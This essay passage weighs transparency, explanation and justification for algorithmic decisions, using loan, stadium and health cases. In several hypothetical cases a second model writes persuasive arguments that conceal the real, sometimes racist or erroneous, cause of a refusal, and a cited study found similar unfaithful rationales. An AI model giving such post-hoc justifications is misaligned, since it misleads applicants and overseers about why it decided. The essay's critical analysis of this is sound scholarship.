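Even if a bank publishes its formula, an applicant may wonder whether it used that formula on her. This worry is reasonable, since SCHUFA reportedly runs other models alongside its published score. It is even harder to see how the bank could reassure her if the model is secret or too complex to follow.

Loi and colleagues rely here on a method from *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017). Kroll's team want organisations to be able to prove what they call procedural regularity, meaning that decisions follow "an announced set of rules consistently applied in each case". They also require organisations to fix the rules before knowing who will be subject to them. Otherwise, a corrupt tax office could choose its victims first and then write a rule that selects them for an audit. Giving extra weight to a certain postcode,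 gender and birth month might single out one person.

For the bank, the method would work like this:

1. Before it takes any applications, the bank computes a short string of characters from its formula and publishes the string. This is a *cryptographic commitment*, and it works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can work out the formula from the string, and the bank can't later produce a different formula that matches it.
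2. When the woman applies, the bank publishes two more commitments, one to her inputs and one to the decision to refuse her.
3. The bank publishes a *zero-knowledge proof* that the committed formula, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed decision. Anyone can check the proof, but checking it reveals nothing else about the formula or the applicant.
4. If she takes the bank to court, the court can order it to reveal the formula and her inputs, and can check that they match what the bank committed to.

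The bank repeats the second and third steps for every applicant. If all its proofs refer to the same committed formula, it has used one formula for everybody.

Decisions that involve chance need an extra precaution, because an organisation could keep repeating a draw until it liked the result. Kroll and colleagues discuss the American lottery that awards 50,000 residence visas a year. Some applicants suspect the government of choosing the winners, and programming errors led it to announce incorrect results for fiscal year 2012. Publishing the software wouldn't help, because the program produces different random numbers each time it runs, and publishing the list of applicants would violate their privacy. Kroll and colleagues propose that the government commit to its software and the list in advance, and generate all the random numbers from a single starting number, called a seed. Independent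 organisations or the applicants would supply the seed. The government could then prove that the draw was honest without naming the applicants.

Kroll and colleagues state that procedural regularity doesn't guarantee good policy. A bank could prove that it had faithfully applied a racist formula. Their method can also prove a few other facts about a rule, such as that an applicant's score would have been the same if her gender had been different, but someone must first decide which facts are worth proving.

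The proofs also don't show that the inputs are true. If the bank enters another customer's missed payment and applies its formula correctly, the proof is still valid. The proof might make the error harder to challenge if a clerk or a judge takes "mathematically verified" to mean that the decision was right.

The method is easiest to imagine for a short formula, and Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that it can be inefficient for some applications. Researchers were still studying how to use it for today's AI systems in 2026. In May of that year, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about such systems without unrestricted access to them, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). They considered zero-knowledge proofs and other approaches, such as repeating a computation to check it.

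### Who decides that a design is justified?

The argument from Rawls works only if the design is justified, and Loi and colleagues say little about who decides that. They write that a justified model has goals and constraints that a reasonable person may want to see promoted, and they ask the public to judge impartially. But reasonable and impartial people disagree about how many innocent fans a stadium may stop to catch one terrorist. They also disagree about what fairness is. Loi and colleagues point out that fairness has several mathematical definitions, and that a model often can't satisfy all of them at once.

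The public may also not be paying attention. *Transparent to whom* argues that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. Face recognition at a stadium would probably attract one, but a regional bank's loan formula might not. If nobody reads what the bank has published, the lack of objections doesn't show whether the formula is justified.

*Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* concludes that full disclosure should normally go to oversight bodies only, although it starts from the position that organisations should publish everything. It gives three reasons: published datasets would expose private information, people who knew how a model worked could game it, and companies insist on their property rights. Design publicity avoids some of these difficulties, because an organisation can describe its data and report its error rates without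 releasing either the data or the model. But people could still use what is published to game the model. Tax inspectors look for signs on a return that correlate with evasion, and if a tax office explained exactly how it translated "probably evading tax" into such signs, evaders would learn what to avoid.

Loi and colleagues answer the objection that publication won't settle anything by saying they never meant it to. The people responsible for a model must state what they take to be the relevant goals, measures and results, and so expose themselves to criticism, but they don't have to convince everyone. The public can then argue about those choices, and designers can revise them as opinions change.

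This is a convincing defence of publication, but it weakens the claim that individual decisions are fair. If people are still debating whether the bank's design is justified, nobody can yet tell the refused applicant that her refusal was procedurally just. The most anyone can say is that it was just if the bank's critics are wrong.

One could answer that people also have to obey laws while they argue about changing them. That is reasonable for a tax office, whose rules come from a legislature that voters can replace. It is less convincing for a bank or a stadium, because nobody elected the owners and the people they turn away have no vote on the design. The Rawlsian argument was about the basic institutions of a society, so it seems to suit public bodies better than the private companies in most of the examples.

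### Retraining

An organisation that retrains its model changes its rule, even if it changes nothing else. Suppose the bank lends in March to a man with an income of €60,000, one year at his address and no missed payments, who scores 20 + 30 + 2 − 0 = 52. In April the bank retrains its model on the latest repayment records, and the points for each thousand euros of income fall from 0.5 to 0.45. His twin sister then applies with identical figures and scores 20 + 27 + 2 − 0 = 49, so the bank refuses her. If the bank committed to each formula in advance, it can prove that it applied the right one both times.

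Loi and colleagues recognise the problem and consider models that change during use "normatively problematic" when the stakes are high. They say that an organisation should at least announce each change and justify it by a considerable improvement in performance. They don't say how large an improvement would be considerable, but the requirement is workable for a bank that retrains its model once a year. Similarly, few people would say that a parliament treats last year's taxpayers unfairly when it changes tax rates.

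This argument is much harder to apply to systems that learn continuously. Kroll and colleagues observe that some models update themselves after every decision, so any description of the rule is out of date as soon as it appears. With such a model, no two applicants face the same rule. The bank could truthfully say that it uses the same learning procedure for everyone, but two people with identical records could still get different decisions because of what other borrowers did between the two applications.

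Language models raise a similar difficulty even if nobody retrains them, since they can give different answers to the same CV. A company could record the seed to make each run repeatable and prove that it hadn't rerun the model until it got the answer it wanted. Two men with the same CV could still get different results. The hospital's patients could too, but there the randomness is meant to give everyone an equal chance. In the screening model, it is a side effect of how the software generates text. The company would need to justify it some other way or remove it.

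### The person wrongly turned away

Suppose a bank refuses loans to 1,000 applicants who score below 50, and 300 of them would have repaid. The bank can't tell which 300. According to Loi and colleagues, it treats all 1,000 justly if its design is justified.

One argument for this view relies on free will. Whether someone repays a loan or reoffends on parole depends partly on choices she hasn't made yet. On some philosophical views, this means nobody could predict the outcome perfectly, even in principle. If there is no fact yet about what she will do, the model isn't missing one. The case then looks more like Rawls's fair bets, where the only standard for a fair result is that people followed a fair procedure.

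The stadium is different, even though it is their main example. A man at the gate either is or isn't the person in the photograph, and no free choice of his will change that. His case resembles Rawls's criminal trial, where a faultless procedure can still end in injustice. So in his case the argument supports only the more modest conclusion that the owners may have done nothing wrong by using the system. It doesn't follow that he got what he was due, and he could reasonably ask for his money back.

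He could also ask a steward to look at his passport. Loi and colleagues reject exceptions because a system can't work if everyone who wants an exception gets one. That is true of letting people in on request, but not of an identity check for anyone the system stops, which would be available to everyone on the same terms and would still keep terrorists out. The stadium therefore can't refuse a second look on grounds of consistency. A design with no easy and reliable way to correct mistakes is hard to justify, and by the argument's own standards the decisions that follow from it are then unjustified too.

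The bank can't check as easily whether a person will repay, so more of its mistakes are unavoidable. But an applicant whose file contains another customer's missed payment wants the bank to apply its rule to her own record, not to make an exception. The argument about wrong predictions doesn't cover wrong records. It is a further question whether the bank must be able to justify refusing her in particular.

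### What developers publish now

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators that range from the sources of training data to protection for whistleblowers. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the Index's three years, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

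The average score had been 58 the year before. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, according to Stanford University (2025). Scores fell partly because the researchers replaced many of the indicators and raised the standard for others. But companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies the team approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Some also stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, which came third, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not in 2025.

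Loi and colleagues would find gaps in each of the four parts. They hold that the people who design a system and the people who use it should have the same goal, because otherwise it is unclear who is responsible for what. A general-purpose model breaks this condition almost by definition. Its developer can publish training objectives and a list of permitted uses, and the Index gives credit for both. But the developer didn't build the model to choose between job applicants, and only the company screening CVs can say what it is looking for and why.

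The translation depends heavily on training data, which is one of the subjects developers disclose least about. The Index's criteria include disclosing the five largest sources of each kind of data and the mix of languages and subjects. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

Developers cover performance best. Most publish test results for their models' abilities and risks, though often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Such overlap can inflate a model's score. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and a model saw 200 of them in training and gets all of those right. If it gets 560 of the other 800 right, the company will report 76%, although the model scored only 70% on the questions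 it hadn't seen.

On consistency, the Index checks whether a developer has published a change log and a policy for numbering and retiring versions of its model. These would help the rejected man find out whether the model had changed since his application. They wouldn't prove which version the company used on him, or that it gave every applicant the same instructions.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't fill these gaps. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download theirs, but scored only 32 and 26. Outsiders can run these models and inspect their workings, which is one kind of openness, but they know little about how the companies built them. Companies that release weights did score higher on average than those that don't.

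Some disclosures aren't meant for decision subjects. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on threats that it had disrupted, including a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, explain that such reports are for governments, security teams and other developers. They want companies to decide who their information is for and which decisions it should help those people make. Both have an interest in the subject, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has published its own recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope advises it. Their advice is still sensible, because a job applicant could read everything that earned IBM its 95 points without learning what an employer using an IBM model had told the model to look for.

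## The case that a person is owed an explanation, or a justification instead

Suppose the bank publishes its goals, its error rates and proof that it applies one formula to everyone, and its critics agree that the design is sound. The woman who scored 32 still has only a refusal letter that gives no reasons. Many philosophers and lawyers think the bank owes her something more personal than a published design, but they disagree about whether that should be an explanation of how it reached its decision or a justification of the decision.

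### Respect, planning and challenge

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, discuss three reasons for wanting explanations. Explaining a decision shows respect, because a person shouldn't have to live with a decision that looks arbitrary to her. It lets her plan, because if she knows how a bank decides, she can arrange her affairs to get a better result. It also lets her challenge the decision, because she can't dispute grounds she doesn't know.

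An explanation may serve one of these purposes but not the others. If the bank tells the applicant that she is 18 points short and that each year at her address is worth 2 points, she can plan. But she may still find it arbitrary to count years at an address, and she can't challenge the missed payment unless the bank tells her it is on her file.

Selbst and Barocas also doubt that explaining a model is enough to show whether its rules are defensible. Once people know how a model works, they usually rely on intuition to judge whether it is fair. If a bank counts years at an address, they can think of a reason, perhaps that settled people are easier to find and have more to lose. Now suppose the data showed that people who apply on Tuesdays repay more reliably, and the formula gave them 2 points. The rule would look absurd, even if the evidence for it were as good as the evidence about addresses.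 Companies value machine learning partly because it finds patterns that nobody would have guessed, so intuition is a poor guide to whether these patterns are acceptable.

Selbst and Barocas conclude that people who want to know why the rules are as they are need an explanation of how the developers built the model. This case for explanation is therefore also a case for design disclosure. The applicant would need her score and some record of why the bank decided to count addresses.

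### Acting and speaking for oneself

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the example of IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to evaluate its teachers. The city used the results to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers couldn't find anyone who could tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, who taught maths, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. Vredenburgh compares such cases to Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without telling him the charge.

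What these people lack, in her view, is the means of *informed self-advocacy*, which consists of three abilities:

- *Representation* is the ability to tell decision-makers about one's interests and values, for instance by commenting on a proposed rule.
- *Agency* is the ability to adapt to the existing rules in order to get what one wants.
- *Accountability* is the ability to get mistakes and unfair decisions put right.

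Agency depends on accountability. It makes little sense to spend years qualifying for a job if you can lose it because of an error that nobody will correct.

An interest in something doesn't automatically give a person a right to it. Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on decision-makers' discretion. She argues that such a limit must protect an important, widespread and threatened interest, do so better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. She confines the right to an explanation to hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. These include private firms if they distribute goods that matter for justice, so a large employer might have to explain its decisions, but a chess club wouldn't.

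Vredenburgh thinks that for representation and accountability, people need to know the relevant rule and the main reasons in its favour. For agency, they need to know the rule and what causes the outcomes it rewards, which in the bank's case means what helps people to repay loans. Neither requires the causal history of a particular refusal, so the right doesn't match the causal definition of interpretability. She thinks knowing what helps people to repay discourages gaming, because it encourages them to become better borrowers instead of collecting points. But the woman also has to know the rule, because paying off her other debts could make her more likely to repay without helping her application if the formula doesn't count debts.

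Someone might object that people need only evidence of wrongdoing, which can be easier to get than an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several service jobs that required a personality test, and every employer rejected him. He had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father complained to the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Behm managed without an explanation, but his father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh thinks most people in Behm's position would not have complained. Someone who learns that she lost a job because of her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, let alone that it is a doubtful sign.

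A more serious difficulty is giving explanations that are both useful and affordable. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, a detailed one may make sense only to experts, and tailoring one to every person would be expensive. Vredenburgh answers that institutions should describe their rules at a high level and provide free help from experts and advocates. When Indiana tried to automate its welfare decisions, people received notices that mentioned a "failure to cooperate" but no longer had a caseworker to tell them which form or signature was missing.

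She uses an Australian program to show that a general description can be enough. The program looked for people who had been overpaid benefits, and estimated their income by dividing their yearly earnings evenly across fortnights. Suppose a fruit picker earned $26,000 in half the year and claimed benefits in the other half, when he earned nothing. The program would assume he had earned $1,000 every fortnight, and might send him a debt notice. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without a detailed account of their own cases.

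That worked because the mistake was in the rule, not in anyone's file. The loan applicant could know that a missed payment lowers her score by 10 points and still not know that the bank thinks she missed one. Vredenburgh accepts that people need more personalised explanations where credit matters more to their prospects, and in this case the applicant mainly needs to know what the bank has recorded about her.

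Other philosophers doubt that there is a general right to an explanation. MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)* summarises an article by Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg, who hold that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, although explanations are sometimes important. Vredenburgh concedes that an explanation can't overturn a decision if there is no way to appeal, and that the real wrong is sometimes the scarcity of good jobs or places, not the secrecy of the rules for getting them. The right she defends is also fairly narrow. When the stakes are high and an institution distributes harms or entitlements, she would forbid procedures so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to comply, but she would accept more abstract explanations when it distributes benefits.

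### Owing someone consideration

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant argue that decision-makers have duties of consideration towards the people they judge, and that automated systems sometimes violate these duties. Some of the duties are practical, and others concern evidence. On evidence, the paper discusses accuracy, the failure to use available evidence, and the use of morally inadmissible evidence.

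Suppose the applicant sent the bank a letter proving that the missed payment wasn't hers, but the bank's software could read only the application form. The bank wronged her by ignoring evidence it had, and an accurate explanation afterwards wouldn't undo that.

Behrends and colleagues think such violations weigh heavily against using opaque systems. One possible connection is that a bank that doesn't know what its model takes into account can't be sure it has considered an applicant properly. The bank therefore has a reason to avoid such a model even if no applicant ever asks a question. The importance of being considered properly also explains why an applicant might feel mistreated by a bank that sends excellent explanations but never reads her replies.

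### Why a justification might be enough

In a March 2026 paper, Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that every reason for wanting transparency is really a reason for wanting justified decisions. They define transparency as openness about how a system works, and justifiability as the system's ability to help people understand why a decision is correct. They consider a decision correct if it meets the standards appropriate to it. A cancer treatment, for instance, should suit the patient's values, and the evidence should support what the doctor expects it to do.

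Those who argue that a person is owed an explanation want more than proof that a system is reliable. If a parole board told a prisoner only that its psychiatrist is nearly always right about who will reoffend, he would still want to know what makes *him* dangerous. This demand differs from design publicity, which relies on evidence about how the whole system performs.

Muralidharan and Savulescu's argument depends on a distinction between motivating reasons, which lead somebody to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. If a manager fires a cashier because he dislikes her, his dislike is his motivating reason. If she has also been stealing from the till, that is a normative reason to fire her, even though it played no part in his decision. Muralidharan and Savulescu treat motivating reasons as causes. A person could therefore know exactly what caused a decision, as the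 causal definition of interpretability requires, and still not know of a single good reason for it.

They imagine a system in which an opaque model makes a recommendation and a second model, trained on sources that include moral philosophy, writes an argument for it. The argument doesn't have to match how the first model reached its recommendation. A person reads the recommendation and the argument, then decides whether to accept the recommendation.

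In their Chemo case, Dave has late-stage cancer and only months to live. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but would probably cause mouth ulcers and loss of appetite. Food is very important in Dave's culture, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy it with his community. His doctor, Susan, leans towards chemotherapy because she overlooks this. The system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity, which correlates with several of the facts that make palliative care right for him.

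From an explanation of how the system works, Dave would learn that his ethnicity influenced the recommendation. He might be offended, choose chemotherapy and regret it. A justification would remind him and Susan how much food matters to him. Muralidharan and Savulescu think this case is typical, because models usually rely on proxies, and people can know which proxy a model used without knowing what it stands for.

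They also argue that Susan needs more than the system's accuracy rate when she disagrees with it. Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose there are only two options for each patient, the system is right about 95% of patients, Susan is right about 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 patients, they will disagree on about 140. The system will be right on about 95 of those and Susan on about 45, so the system is right in only about 68% of their disagreements. Susan could tell which of them is right in this case from an argument that draws her attention to Dave's love of food.

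The case favours them less if the proxy fails. Suppose Dave belongs to the same ethnic group but doesn't care about food and would endure a great deal for another year with his grandchildren. If the second model writes that he values food above all, he can say that this is wrong. But it might instead write a general argument about side effects that would persuade many patients. He would then have no idea that the system had assumed something about him because of his ethnicity, which is what he would need to know.

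### Two cases about loans

Muralidharan and Savulescu accept that a system can give good arguments and still be unfair. In their Bank Loan case, Sam, who is Black and has a credit score of 680, applies for a loan. The opaque model is racist and recommends refusing him. The second model generates the argument that his score is below 720, a reasonable minimum for a cautious bank. But the bank typically turns down similar white applicants only if they score below 660, which would be a reasonable minimum for a bolder bank. The banker finds each argument convincing and doesn't remember the arguments about other applicants.

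They agree that this is procedurally unfair but deny that revealing how the model works is the remedy. Explaining why the bank refused Sam wouldn't show how it treats others, so someone would still have to compare many decisions. They think even seeing the whole model wouldn't be enough, since a fair model might use race or something correlated with it. That claim depends on what it means to treat like cases alike.

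Muralidharan and Savulescu's Fair Bank Loan case is meant to show that openness isn't necessary either. Shyam, an Indian man with a score of 680, asks a banker for a loan. She works without software and refuses him because she requires 700, a rule she applies to everyone in similar circumstances. That seems fair. In a second version, she uses a system that recommends the same decisions and gives the same reason, but a hidden rule requires 710 from Indian applicants. By chance, no Indian applicant has scored between 700 and 710. Muralidharan and Savulescu hold that her decisions are still fair, because she makes the same ones as before, for the same reasons.

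They still call for regular audits to check that the justifications for different decisions are consistent, and for openness about the training data and the methods used to validate the model. This keeps a good part of design disclosure, though they don't require the bank to reveal how the model works.

### When a good reason hides the real one

An audit for consistency would catch the bank in Sam's case if the second model's justifications cited a minimum score of 720 for him and 660 for a white applicant. But the model could instead cite a recent job change to justify refusing Sam, and savings to justify a loan to a white applicant with the same score. These justifications don't contradict each other. For the audit to work, each justification would have to include a rule precise enough to check against other files, such as "we refuse everyone who scores below 720".

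Arcuschin and colleagues found something very similar when they compared pairs of loan applications that differed in only one respect. An audit of real files would be less likely to reveal it, because few real applicants are so alike.

An auditor could do the same by submitting Sam's application again with a name and address more common among white applicants, and checking whether the recommendation changes. She wouldn't have to look inside the model, so Muralidharan and Savulescu could welcome this test. But she would learn about a *cause* of the recommendation, not a reason in its favour. Muralidharan and Savulescu's argument is much stronger against requiring people to inspect a model's workings than against requiring them to know what its decisions depend on.

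Individual applicants have the same problem. The neighbour with an income of 60, one year at her address and a clean record should score 52 and get a loan. But if someone else's missed payment is on her file, the model gives her 42 and recommends refusal. The second model then generates a good argument for refusing her, which is that she moved recently and people who have just moved repay less often. Both claims are true, so she can't rebut them, and neither leads her to the false entry. A causal explanation would take one sentence: the bank would have lent to her if the missed payment had not been on her file.

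Muralidharan and Savulescu could reply that this justification is bad because the bank lends to other people who moved a year ago. They also expect a second model to make more factual and logical errors, which an expert reader can catch, when it defends a mistaken recommendation. That may often be true, but the neighbour's letter contains no errors, and a reader would have to compare it with other letters to see what is wrong. An audit might eventually make that comparison, but she needs to know now which entry to dispute.

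Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, raise a similar complaint about post-hoc explanations in general, which they call "insincere-by-design". Different explanations may fit the same decision, and none of them has to include the actual reason. Babic and Cohen conclude that such explanations often fail to help people plan or to show why a system made its decision.

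Babic and Cohen add that people can't use post-hoc explanations to work out whom to blame. If the bank refused Sam because of his credit score, he may be disappointed but has little reason for resentment, whereas he has every reason if it refused him because he is Black. The argument about the minimum score would be the same either way. Babic and Cohen prefer models that are simple enough to understand directly, such as short decision trees. They accept that these are sometimes less accurate, but think it better to face that trade-off than to pretend that post-hoc explanations avoid it.

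A justification isn't necessarily insincere, because it doesn't have to claim to describe the decision process. The bank could write, "Here is why we think it is right to refuse you." But if the letter begins "We refused you because", most people will expect the actual cause. If a second model has supplied a reason that differs from that cause, the letter misleads them, even if the reason is excellent.

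People also plan badly if the reason they are given isn't the one the model used. Sam might spend two years raising his score to 720, then find that the model requires 750 from Black applicants. Muralidharan and Savulescu admit that a justification may be a bad guide to changing the model's output. They answer that Sam needs to satisfy the banker, not the model, and that a banker who sees no good argument for refusing him will lend to him. So this part of their case, like the argument about Shyam, depends on what the banker does.

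### Whether the banker really decides

In Fair Bank Loan, no Indian applicant fell into the gap between 700 and 710, but only by luck. A real bank would eventually have an Indian applicant who did. If 2% of Indian applicants score in that range, the chance that none of the first 50 does is about 36%, and the chance that none of the first 500 does is about one in 24,000.

Muralidharan and Savulescu consider what would happen if an Indian applicant scored 705. If the second model reported the score correctly, the banker would notice that it was above 700. If the model invented a lower score, she could see that it didn't match the credit report. In either case she could reject the recommendation and make the loan, so the bank's procedure wouldn't be unfair even though the model would be.

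This is a good reply if she would reject the recommendation. The fairness of her procedure then doesn't depend on who applies, because her rule is 700 whatever the model recommends. If she would have gone along with the model, her rule for Indian applicants was 710 all along, and it was only by luck that no one found out. Rawls's condition that people must actually carry out a procedure applies here too, since a banker who says the minimum is 700 but accepts whatever the software recommends isn't carrying out the procedure she describes.

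If she rarely overrules the software, it might be because the software is rarely wrong or because she doesn't check. To find out which, the bank could add 100 files to her queue, without telling her, in which the recommendation breaks the 700 rule. If she catches 95 of them, she is making the decisions, but if she catches only ten, the model is making nearly all of them.

Muralidharan and Savulescu acknowledge that people may fall for bad arguments. They reply that this doesn't make good arguments any weaker, that a justifiable system should also be reliable, and that people are better at spotting errors in someone else's reasoning than at reasoning well themselves. This is convincing for Susan, who is an expert, has her own opinion about Dave's treatment, and can take time over it, but less so for a banker who has to get through 200 files that day.

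The opaque model's contribution is also unclear. If the banker enforces the 700 rule in every case, the rule decides who gets a loan, and the bank could drop the model and use the rule alone, as Rudin would recommend. If she lets the model's recommendation override the rule, the model's own standards matter after all, and people have a reason to want to know them.

The chemo example doesn't have this difficulty. The second model offers an argument about one patient, not a rule for everyone, and Dave can decide whether to act on it. If the argument is sound, it hardly matters to him whether it also caused the model's output. A loan applicant can't reject the bank's decision, and the bank has an interest in making its refusals sound right. The case for justification alone is therefore much stronger for advice that people can reject than for decisions that others make about them.

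### Whether to expect more of algorithms than of people

Muralidharan and Savulescu also point out that when a banker works without software, people ask whether her stated reasons are reasonable, whether she applies them consistently, and whether her decisions follow from them. Nobody tries to read her mind. In their view, it would be unfair to demand more when she uses an algorithm.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues had already argued against such a double standard in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018). People often decide on hunches they can't put into words. A credit officer may be influenced in the first few seconds by whether an applicant has shaved, and later give a respectable reason without realising he has invented it. Yet the law generally requires only that officials and judges give the kind of reasons people give in everyday life.

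Zerilli and colleagues describe such reasons using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining behaviour. The physical stance appeals to physics and chemistry, the design stance to how the parts work together, and the intentional stance to beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that is a good explanation even without a description of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithmic decisions should be similar in kind, without details of the machinery.

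Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation but worry that regulators will set the bar too high. In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some systems based on neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues fear such rules would keep these systems out of the fields that might gain the most from them.

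Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard with the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8 that crashed and killed 189 people. An automatic system pushed the plane's nose down after a faulty sensor misreported its angle. The most important fact is that the designers had made the system heavily dependent on a single sensor. Saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it would leave this out, so anyone who wants to prevent another crash needs an explanation of the design.

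Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that explaining behavior by how something works, rather than by reasons, can matter for people too. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, it is better to mention the disorder than to look for the person's reasons. But people understand the design of most algorithms better than that of the brain, and can change it more easily. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we are more responsible for what algorithms do, and should by default hold them to a higher standard.

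They also argue that some models have nothing like beliefs that a person could describe. A network that recognises dogs might use a quantity such as one pixel's value to the seventh power divided by the cube of another's. That quantity may affect the answer without corresponding to anything in the picture that people have a word for. In such cases, only an explanation of the design is available. The 2026 findings about readable neurons make this less of a worry for language models, although it may still be impossible to describe in ordinary words what hundreds of thousands of neurons do together.

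The two sides partly have different audiences in mind. A refused applicant needs reasons she can use, much as Zerilli and colleagues say. Investigators who want to know why a model keeps making the same mistake need to know about its design, as Günther and Kasirzadeh say. A bank could meet both needs. The disagreement matters more when the most accurate model available is opaque. Even then, Günther and Kasirzadeh allow that the benefits of such a model may sometimes outweigh the case for a higher standard, so the two sides now disagree mainly about who has to make the argument.

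The comparison with people also overlooks relevant differences. If one loan officer in 100 is prejudiced, perhaps 1% of applicants will meet him, whereas a prejudiced model assesses everyone. Some philosophers add that people who give a reason tend to hold themselves to it afterwards. A banker who has told one customer that the minimum credit score is 700 will find it awkward to refuse the next one at 705. An argument written by a second model has no such effect on the first model's later decisions.

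It is also much easier to experiment on a model than on a person. The bank can run an application repeatedly with and without the missed payment, but a loan officer who has seen the entry can't forget it and decide again. Günther and Kasirzadeh hold that important decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost, and they say that Zerilli and colleagues agree. Running one file twice costs very little, so the bank should be willing to do it for any applicant who asks whether an entry changed the decision, even though no loan officer could do the same for her.

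## Whether unfairness can be seen in a published model

Running an application twice can show whether one entry changed one decision, but not whether the bank's rule is unfair to a group. Reading the rule may not show that either, even if the rule is as short as the loan formula.

Suppose the bank's applicants fall into two groups that repay equally well. Movers have lived at their current address for one year on average, perhaps because many of them rent or work on short contracts. Stayers average eight years. The formula gives 2 points for each year, so movers get 14 fewer points than stayers on average. A typical mover with no missed payments needs an income of 56 to reach the threshold of 50, while a typical stayer needs only 28. Anyone can see the weight of 2 in the published formula, but the formula contains no information about who moves or who repays.

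A weight like this can result from honest fitting. Among both movers and stayers, people who have been at an address for longer may repay more often, even though movers as a whole repay as well as stayers. A formula fitted to everyone together then applies that pattern to the difference in time at an address between the two groups, which penalises movers. If the bank's records had included group membership, the computer could have fitted a bonus for movers that cancelled the penalty.

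### What an auditor would need

To find the problem, an auditor needs to know each applicant's group, what the bank decided, and who repaid. The table uses invented figures to show what she might find.

| | Movers | Stayers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 800 |
| Refused | 500 | 200 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 350 | 100 |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 44% | 12.5% |
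| Share of accepted applicants who repay | 90% | 87.5% |

The bank turns away 44% of the movers who would have repaid, but only 12.5% of the stayers who would have. It can't calculate these percentages from its own records, because it never learns what the people it refused would have done. It sees only the last row, where movers do slightly better, which is weak evidence that they face a higher bar. To get better evidence, the bank could lend to a random sample of applicants who score below 50 and see how many repay.

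As Loi and colleagues warned, no single explanation would reveal such a disparity, because a stayer with the same inputs would get the same explanation. A few cases might not reveal it either. If the auditor checked only ten good borrowers from each group, there would be about an 8% chance that the bank had refused no more movers than stayers among them.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

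Error rates for each group would expose the bank's problem, but they can look fine if the developer has chosen the wrong thing to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known example, a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. Patients in the 97th percentile or above qualified automatically, and those from the 55th to the 96th might qualify, depending on what their doctor said.

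The researchers used 100,009 yearly risk scores to compare Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses on average than white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was the algorithm's target, which was what patients would cost. Its developers used cost to stand in for need, but health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, because Black patients had less access to care. Suppose a hospital spends $2,500 a year on each chronic illness of a white patient and $2,000 on each illness of a Black patient. If patients qualify at a predicted cost of $10,000, a white patient qualifies with four illnesses and a Black patient only with five, even if every prediction is correct.

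*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that the real predictions were about equally good for both groups. If a developer had published error rates by race, measured against cost, they would therefore have looked reassuring.

Obermeyer's team found the problem because it had unusually good data: the scores, the inputs, the objective and a detailed record of what happened to the patients. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, researchers often have to study such systems from outside, where they can document a disparity but find it hard to learn why it arises. Publishing the design alone would have revealed that the algorithm predicted cost, and someone who knew about unequal access to care might have become suspicious. But the team needed the health records to show how much sicker the Black patients were.

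Muralidharan and Savulescu instead conclude from the case that knowing how the algorithm calculated expected cost doesn't settle whether help should go to the patients with the greatest need. They argue that cost might be a fair measure if help should go to those who would benefit most, and if patients who use less care would benefit less. They are right that somebody has to choose the goal. But the second assumption is doubtful, because a programme that helps people get care might most benefit those who have had trouble getting it.

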